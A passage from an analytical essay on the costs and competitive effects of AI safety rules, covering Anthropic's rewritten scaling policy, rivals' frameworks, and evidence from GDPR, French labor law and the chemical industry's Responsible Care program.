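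Anthropic's experience counts against Porter and van der Linde's idea that a stricter rule may have a lower net cost. By the company's own account, ASL-3 was manageable, but meeting the requirements of the higher levels would have caused a delay that could have ended its position as a leading developer. A redesign that made strong security cheap may still be possible, but the policy did not lead to one in time.

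The tests couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold either. In biology, Anthropic's models eventually passed most of the company's quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such a trial ends, the company has a more capable model, and the trial provides little evidence about the new model's risk.

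The same uncertainty caused much less trouble at ASL-3 because the precautions were easy to take. A developer that doesn't know whether its model is dangerous can add a classifier anyway, and if the danger turns out to be small, it has wasted a little computing power. It can't as easily stop work for two years, so when a safeguard is that disruptive and the test result is uncertain, developers argue about the test instead of acting.

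Karnofsky says he felt this pressure himself. Finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have badly damaged the company, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. Outsiders can't easily check this because the people under pressure also judged the evidence. This kind of pressure can hide how much a strict rule would set a company back.

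The threshold for automating AI research shows how hard it is to write a better test. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, restated it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic's main measure of a dramatic speedup is a doubling of the rate of progress. If effective computing power (the combined gain from more chips and better methods) normally grew ninefold in a year, a doubling would mean roughly 81-fold growth in a year, as much as two normal years would bring.

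People can still disagree about whether this threshold has been met, even though it looks precise. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with AI responsible for much of the gain. That resembles the threshold, but the policy refers to overall ability, not just well-specified tasks. It also compares current progress with a period before AI contributed much to research, while METR's estimate uses a baseline of a year earlier, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI.

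METR, an outside reviewer with extensive access, couldn't settle the matter either. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What replaced the pause

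Anthropic removed the pause commitment on February 24, 2026, and had never announced a pause under it. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safeguards for the most capable models are now mostly industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone.

For its own work, Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. In each report, it must describe the remaining risks and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model above the threshold for automated research and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. METR's review in November went beyond this requirement, since Anthropic had not concluded that its models were above the threshold.

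Karnofsky expects the Roadmap to work much as the classifiers did, through goals that people at the company believe they can reach. The early results are encouraging but limited. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of matching, by January 1, 2027, the combined ability of outside bug hunters to find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons classifiers. It was only moderately confident that it would succeed, but it finished on October 6, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). One of the goals it met in April was easier, because it required Anthropic only to launch some ambitious security research projects, not to make them work.

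If a company sets only the goals it expects to reach without losing its place in the market, its protocol will rarely cause a serious delay, however dangerous its models become. The lack of delay is then partly a result of how the company chose its goals, so it is poor evidence about how much keeping risks low would slow development.

The Risk Reports may make it easier for staff to be honest about high risks, because finding one no longer triggers a pause. The August report, which disclosed the gap in the classifiers, also gave a less favorable assessment of the risks than the February report. But the change also makes it easier to continue after an unfavorable finding, so better information will reduce risk only if managers, customers or governments act on it.

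### The argument about competitors

Anthropic justifies dropping the pause mainly by arguing that the overall danger depends on what every leading developer does. If one stops to build safeguards while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a reason to slow down.

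Karnofsky's point limits what the safety agreements modeled by Han and colleagues could achieve. If some developers would rather race whatever the others do, a promise by Anthropic to be careful as long as those developers are careful too will not change their behavior, and only an outside authority could. His description of these rivals may be accurate, but he doesn't name them, and it is a convenient belief for a company that wants to keep developing AI.

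Provisions about rivals existed before the rewrite. METR suggested in its 2023 proposal that a careful developer might continue development if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried every other way to stop them. Anthropic's older policy had a similar exception, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own.

| Framework | Situation | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
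| Anthropic, before February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its own safeguards, but must acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Anthropic clearly has the lead, or all close rivals have strong safeguards | Must delay a highly capable model until its own safeguards are good enough |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May adjust its requirements if it says so publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm |
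| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | May decide not to adopt some of the protections itself |

OpenAI's exception is narrower than Google DeepMind's. It applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system. Before using it, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has changed, and it must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Google DeepMind describes some of its protections as recommendations for the whole industry, which leaves it more room to wait for others.

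The current version of Anthropic's policy changes the default. Under the old version, the company had to pause unless it could point to a careless rival. Now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful or well behind. The difference is greatest when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it concedes will often be the case. The old rule would then have led to a delay, while the new one lets the company decide.

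A recent proposal gives a rough idea of how much competition affects the delay Anthropic will accept. Dario Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before any developer can use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Anthropic itself is trying out a 14-day wait, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company is therefore prepared to wait four to six times as long if its competitors have to wait too. Proposing a delay is easier than carrying one out, so the comparison may overstate its willingness.

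### A broken promise, or a promise that never bound

Some critics see the February rewrite as a broken promise. Employees had described the policy to outsiders as a firm commitment, and one critic recalls hearing this more than a dozen times. Others say people chose jobs or supported the company partly because of it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

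Karnofsky replies that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy, and that he expected a new kind of rule to change a great deal. He accepts that the company let people believe the policy was more binding than it was. The text did allow revisions, but the critics have the stronger argument. Most readers would expect a right to revise a safety policy to cover improving the tests and safeguards, but not removing the pause that made the rest of the policy a commitment.

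Another criticism is that a company that can rewrite its rule when the rule becomes burdensome never learns how burdensome a binding rule would be. Anthropic met the ASL-3 requirements, which were manageable, and changed the policy before the higher levels came into force. Its record therefore shows how much burden a developer will accept voluntarily, but nobody has observed the burden of the stricter commitment. Karnofsky gave the only available estimate, a pause that could have lasted years, while arguing that Anthropic should not accept such a pause.

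Changing the policy still took a year of work. Karnofsky began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and he thinks the old requirements distorted the company's planning and risk assessments every day during that time. This is a real burden of commitment, though far smaller than that of a long pause. The delay also gives some support to the idea that a public rule can restrain managers for a while without outside enforcement.

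Karnofsky claimed that no leading developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI held back Astra when it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. That complicates his claim, but OpenAI could build the missing safeguards in weeks. The episode therefore fits his view that achievable targets work, and it doesn't show that OpenAI would have waited for years.

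Anthropic chose to delay its next model's pre-training in November, though no rule required it. Amodei called a delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead can give up six weeks and stay ahead, whereas a two-year pause would leave it far behind. The November delay is consistent with the argument against an open-ended commitment, and it shows that Anthropic can still slow down without one. But a rival or regulator could not have predicted the delay from the policy, and would have had no basis in the policy to object if Anthropic had gone ahead.

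Critics also question whether Anthropic should be at the frontier at all. Amodei argues that the company creates a "Race to the Top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and getting other companies to copy them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) responds that this also encourages rivals to race toward more powerful AI, and that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. If so, a full account of the policy's effect on the pace of AI would have to include its effect on other companies as well as on Anthropic.

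Amodei now wants a law to do much of what the original policy promised. ABC News reports that he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is consistent with Anthropic's argument that such a rule has to apply to everyone. Such a law would have the same problems as the old policy, because a regulator would need tests to determine when a model has crossed a threshold, and companies would still have a strong reason to argue that their models had not.

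### What one company's account can show

The classifiers are a good counterexample to the claim that safety rules are only a burden and never lead to useful innovation, but one case can't show how often they do. Anthropic's founders and many of its staff cared about safety before the company had a policy, so the same rule might have achieved much less at a company where few people wanted it to work.

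Nearly all the evidence about causes and about the policy's burdens also comes from Anthropic. The failures it admitted were its reason for loosening the policy, so admitting them served its interests. That weakens the usual reason to trust admissions of failure more than claims of success. Outside reviewers such as METR can check some of the company's technical judgments, but they can't find out what its researchers would have worked on without the policy.

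Anthropic could easily publish some of the missing facts. The most useful would be the dates when Claude Opus 4 was otherwise ready for release and when its ASL-3 safeguards were ready. If the safeguards were ready later than the model, the gap would be an upper limit on the delay that ASL-3 caused. Without those dates, the drop in the computing power that one safeguard needs does not show whether the policy sped up or slowed down Anthropic's development.

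## When compliance becomes an advantage over rivals

A safety rule can help a developer compete even while slowing it down, if the rule slows its rivals more. Suppose two developers, A and B, each need 10 months to produce a new model. If A finds a faster way to test and cuts its time to 9 months, it finishes a month before B and the public gets a new model sooner. If a rule instead raises A's time to 11 months and B's to 14, A finishes three months before B, but both models arrive later.

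A safety rule can give a company an advantage by lowering its own costs or by making development more expensive for its competitors. Economists call the second effect "raising rivals' costs." It can be worth a lot to the company, but only a fall in the company's own costs speeds up development as a whole. The company's profits don't show whether the rule sped up development, because they could come from either effect.

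### Fixed costs and company size

Rules tend to favor large companies when compliance costs every company about the same. If lawyers, reports and audits cost $5 million a year, that is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.01 percent for one that takes in $50 billion. Lawmakers often respond by exempting small companies, but this gives companies a reason to stay small.

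French labor law shows how strong that reason can be. A firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 percent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and follow many other rules. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) studied the effect on patents using data on 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms with patents generally rose with firm size, but it dropped suddenly just below 50 employees and rose more slowly above 50 than it had among smaller firms. The same slowdown doesn't appear in data from Britain and the United States, which have no large jump in labor rules at 50 employees.

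Firms just below the limit might differ from others in some hidden way, so Aghion and colleagues also studied how manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their products rose. Firms normally patent more when their market grows, but those with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, presumably because they would have had to cross the limit to serve the extra customers.

In an economic model fitted to these results, the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and lower innovation across the economy by an estimated 5.7 percent. The rules discouraged only incremental inventions, though. A small improvement may not be worth a new set of obligations, but a breakthrough can make a firm so much larger that the obligations hardly matter.

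New York's AI law exempts developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less, according to The Paypers. This threshold probably discourages few developers from growing. Suppose that compliance costs $5 million a year and a developer keeps 20 percent of each extra dollar of revenue as profit. It would need $25 million of extra revenue to cover the cost, so the law would discourage growth only in a developer that expected its revenue to level off between $500 million and $525 million, and few AI companies that reach that size plan to stop growing.

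The exemption is less helpful to developers above the revenue threshold. A company with $600 million in revenue faces roughly the same fixed compliance cost as OpenAI, which earns about 80 times as much. The threshold is also based on what a company can afford rather than how dangerous its models are, so a small developer with a dangerous model is exempt.

Thresholds based on computing power have a different weakness, because a fixed number of operations will cover smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, note that training with 10^26 operations, a common threshold, cost roughly $100 million when researchers proposed that threshold in 2023. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have addressed this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train.

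### What Europe's data-protection law did to small companies

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, resembles AI rules more closely than French labor law does. It covers software companies, relies on broad principles and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store. They found that GDPR drove out more than a third of the available apps and that the rate of new launches fell by 47.2 percent. Many of the apps that were never launched would have become popular, because developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed.

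The law probably didn't cause most of this drop. Google was carrying out its first large purge of outdated apps at the time, according to a response from the University of Oxford (2022). Its store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the law took effect. The law also applied to Apple's apps, but Apple had always removed old apps as it went along, and its store showed no similar drop.

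A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues is better evidence that the law had some effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the harm because it missed developers who had left the business, but it doesn't support blaming the law for the loss of a third of the store's apps.

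The evidence that large companies gained ground on small ones is stronger. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors they used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after the law took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer vendors for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues) followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose while most vendors lost share.

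A vendor can gain market share this way and still lose business. Suppose a large vendor has 60 of the 100 contracts in a market. If websites cancel 15 contracts and only three of them are with the large vendor, its share rises from 60 to 67 percent even though it has fewer customers. The vendor gains an advantage because its rivals lost more contracts, and no one's work got faster or cheaper.

The shift mostly faded by the end of 2018. An earlier version of the study, *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), reports that concentration among advertising vendors rose by 25.3 percent at first and was still 6.3 percent higher at the end of the year. Small vendors may have adapted, or websites may have noticed that nobody was enforcing the law, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. Vendor use had also been growing for years, which would have hidden part of any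 lasting loss.

Martin and von Grafenstein (*Innovation and the GDPR*, 2026) reviewed the wider literature expecting to find modest effects, and concluded that the GDPR has significantly harmed European innovation. They think small and young firms probably suffer most, because large ones have more legal staff and more data of their own. They also describe one study in which compliance seems to have made companies better at their work. Among 11 large American financial companies, those with more European business later invested more in AI and had more AI innovations that raised revenue. The law had forced them to put their data in order, which they needed to do for AI anyway.

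That kind of advantage would speed up development, and it fits Porter's idea that a rule can overcome delay inside a firm. The sample is tiny, just eleven very rich companies, although leading AI developers are rich too. The results for German firms were more ambiguous. Their sales from incremental innovations rose by 1.8 percent and their sales from radical ones fell by 0.9 percent, the opposite of the French pattern. Martin and von Grafenstein suspect that many of the "innovations" were changes that made a product legal without improving it, though the firms may instead have found ways to improve existing products while reorganizing their data.

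### Do customers pay for compliance?

A developer could recover the cost of compliance if customers preferred a model with better safeguards. The most encouraging evidence comes from ISO 9001, an international quality-management standard that companies in many industries adopt voluntarily. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the standard with similar companies that didn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and wages grew faster.

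It isn't clear that customers were rewarding the certificate. Writing down its procedures may have lowered a company's costs by making it more efficient. Or companies that already planned to expand may have sought certification because a large customer asked for it. Matching companies on past size and growth can't account for differences in their plans.

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a less encouraging precedent, and it resembles voluntary AI frameworks more closely. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster had damaged every chemical company's reputation. King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Each company chose its own targets, assessed its own progress and sent the results to the association, which had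 never expelled a member for falling short.

Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports Lenox's finding that members reduced pollution significantly more slowly than the chemical industry as a whole, after allowing for plant size and products. King and Lenox describe how this could happen. A code makes careful and careless companies look alike from outside, so a careless one has good reason to join but little reason to do what the code requires. After an accident, it can point to its membership as evidence that it wasn't negligent.

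An outside check is the obvious remedy, and the program made one compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on chemical accidents either. Certification may have achieved so little because the code set no pollution limit, which left certifiers with little to check except procedures. Illinois and the White House accord both rely on outside auditors, who could run into the same problem if they check only that a developer followed a framework it wrote for itself.

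Evidence about AI customers is much thinner. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, finds encouragement in the car industry. Ford offered seat belts for $9 in 1956 and promoted safety heavily, but gained no edge over its competitors. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959, let other carmakers use it, and became one of the best-known car brands in the world. Two carmakers with opposite results can't show whether safety attracts customers, and Volvo's success may have come from things other than the belt, since its rivals could offer the same one.

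Arbel's own proposals suggest that AI customers don't yet pay enough for safety. They include a tax credit, perhaps 10 percent, for customers who buy certified AI services, and priority in government purchasing for developers that lead on safety. These rewards would hardly be necessary if buyers already strongly preferred safer models. They also work only if certifiers can tell which models are safer, and Arbel acknowledges that many safety benchmarks mostly track how capable a model is.

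Some buyers put other considerations ahead of safeguards. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) describes a congressional report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. Startups and large companies choose these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. The report's examples include Airbnb and DoorDash. The report's sponsors regard the trend as a security risk, so they had a reason to make it look widespread. A company may also sensibly use a cheap model for harmless tasks and a better-protected one for the rest. Even so, the trend is hard to reconcile with the idea that most business customers will pay extra for a developer's safeguards.

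Government contracts can help or hurt a developer that adopts safety protocols. The congressional report recommends barring the Chinese models from federal contract work, which would help careless American developers as much as careful ones. Arbel cites Anthropic's clash with the Defense Department in early 2026 as a sign of how much federal purchasing matters even to a leading developer. The clash was over Anthropic's limits on military uses of its models, so it also shows that a developer can lose a customer over its restrictions. Limits on use are different from reliability, though, and the same customer might gladly pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes.

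Insurers could reward compliance by charging careful developers less. To set the discount, an insurer needs a record of losses with and without the safeguards, but no such record exists for the rare disasters that protocols mainly address. Discounts are more plausible for everyday failures such as leaked data or deleted files.

Anthropic's commercial success doesn't show whether its reputation for caution attracts customers. Its models are also among the most capable available, and customers may be buying them for that reason alone. A better test would compare two models with similar ability and price but different safeguards, and see which one businesses choose. The results would still need careful interpretation, because customers experience some safeguards as refusals and interrupted tasks.

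### What early adopters gain when the law catches up

A developer that voluntarily adopts a safety practice might benefit later, when a law makes its rivals adopt it too. The developer already has the staff and procedures, while an unprepared rival may have to hold back a release. Anthropic was in roughly this position when California passed SB 53.

An early adopter saves less on set-up costs than it seems. Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a protocol three years before the law takes effect, and its rival spends the same amount when it does. At a 10 percent annual return, the developer's $50 million would have grown to about $67 million by then, so adopting early leaves it $17 million worse off. If the rival can copy published methods and hire experienced people, it may need only $30 million, and the gap grows to $37 million.

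The early adopter can still come out ahead if its rival isn't ready for the law. In the earlier example of a developer with OpenAI's revenue, a 28-day delay cost $384 million in sales, ten times the larger of these gaps. The early adopter wouldn't win all of those sales, but it might not need many to come out ahead. Most of the gain from moving early therefore comes from a rival's delay, which doesn't speed up AI development as a whole.

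Whether rivals suffer such a delay depends on how much notice they get and what happens if they miss the deadline. The GDPR gave companies two years' notice, but Johnson and colleagues found that three quarters of the drop in vendor use came within a two-day window around the enforcement deadline. Websites may have prepared in advance, but few seem to have thought it worthwhile to switch early, which would have meant giving up useful services while their competitors kept theirs. Enforcement was then so light that, in German surveys described by Martin and von Grafenstein, almost 80 percent of companies still hadn't fully implemented the law six years later. Companies that had complied on time were therefore still competing with rivals that hadn't fully complied.

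An early adopter also risks lawmakers choosing a different method. Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for automated AI research several times, and a law based on an abandoned version would have forced the company to redo some of its work. A developer can reduce this risk by helping to write the law, but it may then favor requirements that its rivals would find hardest to meet.

Even without a new law, courts could give early adopters an advantage, again by raising the costs of developers that lag behind. Arbel notes that an industry's best practices can become the standard of "reasonable care" in negligence cases. If most leading developers screen requests for weapons research, one that doesn't would have more trouble defending itself in court after an attack.

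The clearest winners from the GDPR were companies that sold compliance tools and services. The earlier version of Johnson and colleagues' study found that use of privacy-related vendors more than doubled during 2018. Martin and von Grafenstein trace a compliance software industry to the law, much of it in America rather than Europe. An AI developer could similarly sell a classifier or a testing system to later adopters. This would earn the seller money and lower the buyers' costs, so it is one of the few early-adopter gains that could speed up the industry. But a developer that publishes its methods for everyone's safety, as Volvo did with the seat belt, gives up much of this income.

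### Letting AI do the compliance work

AI could reduce the fixed compliance costs that burden small developers. O'Keefe and Frazier, who describe themselves as being on opposite sides of the AI regulation debate, agree that future systems will do many compliance tasks cheaply. These include running standard safety tests, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, monitoring for incidents, writing transparency reports and corresponding with regulators.

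Other tasks would stay expensive. An AI agent that works only on a computer can't physically guard a data center, and some testing depends on people, such as experts who invent new ways to misuse a model. Automation also can't shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a required six-month delay before a developer distributes a model's weights.

Paul Ohm, a law professor, expects automation to bring the cost of most compliance close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect the remaining costs to be larger. Neither side has measured this at an AI developer, but the structure of a safety review supports O'Keefe and Frazier. Suppose a review requires eight days of standard tests and paperwork and a 20-day trial with human participants. If staff do one after the other and AI cuts the time for tests and paperwork by 90 percent, the review falls from 28 days to about 21. If staff already do the tests and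 paperwork during the trial, the release date doesn't change.

The possible savings on compliance staff are also modest in most industries. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that an average American firm spends 1.34 percent of its labor costs on regulatory tasks, so even free compliance labor would save it only that much. A frontier developer probably spends a larger share, but its biggest compliance burdens are likely to be delay and the computing power for monitoring, which cheaper paperwork wouldn't reduce much.

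Small developers would gain the most from automated testing. Trials that measure how much a model helps a novice make a pathogen now rely heavily on human experts, whom a large company can afford more easily than a startup can. O'Keefe and Frazier therefore suggest that a law could take effect only once the technology is ready. In their illustration, a ban on exporting the weights of models that provide such help would begin one month after the government found that an adequate automated test existed. The test would have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and have false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each.

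When dangerous models are rare, even a test with a 1 percent error rate will flag mostly harmless ones. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the test will flag about ten harmless models for every dangerous one, and the developer of each harmless model will want an expensive human trial to show that it is safe. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that someone who wanted to build a dangerous model could use the test to guide its training.

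A more basic problem with waiting for automation, which its proponents acknowledge, is that the dangerous ability may arrive before a cheap test for it. The law would then be inactive when the public most needed it, although developers who wanted to sell the test would have a strong reason to build it.

Automated compliance would speed up development by lowering costs for every developer, but because they would all benefit, none would gain a lasting advantage. A leading developer might gain a temporary one by using its own unreleased models for compliance before rivals can buy anything as good. Regulators would need to check that work, because a developer could mislead the system by giving it incomplete information.

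### Conditions that researchers could test

Five conditions would make compliance more likely to give a developer an advantage. The studies of other industries directly support some of them. The evidence for the rest comes from economic models or a single AI company's experience.

| Condition | How to test it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Many releases share the set-up cost | Compliance cost per release falls as a developer releases more models | Mostly arithmetic from the earlier break-even example; no study in this section measures cost per release |
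| Targets are achievable | Developers meet them on time without weakening them | Mainly Anthropic's experience with its classifiers and higher security levels; the many German firms that hadn't fully implemented the GDPR are consistent with it |
| Rivals face similar rules | Customers don't move to developers outside the rules | Mainly economic models of racing; American firms' use of Chinese models shows that customers have alternatives |
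| Outsiders can verify compliance | Audit results predict which developers later have incidents | Responsible Care members lagged without outside checks, but certification brought no detectable improvement |
| Buyers or regulators act on what they learn | The better-protected of two similar models sells for more or gets through review sooner | ISO 9001 adopters grew faster, for uncertain reasons; much of the GDPR's effect on vendors faded while enforcement was weak |

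Only the first two conditions mainly affect a developer's own costs. The other three mostly determine whether it loses customers while it complies, so a developer could meet all five and still release its models later than it would have without a rule.

The condition about verification may be the easiest to test soon. When Illinois starts requiring annual audits in 2028, researchers could compare developers' incidents before and after, much as Vidovic and colleagues did for chemical plants. But they would have only a handful of companies to study instead of 821 plants, and audits may lead companies to report more incidents even if fewer occur. A count of serious failures that outsiders discovered would be harder to distort than one based on company reports.
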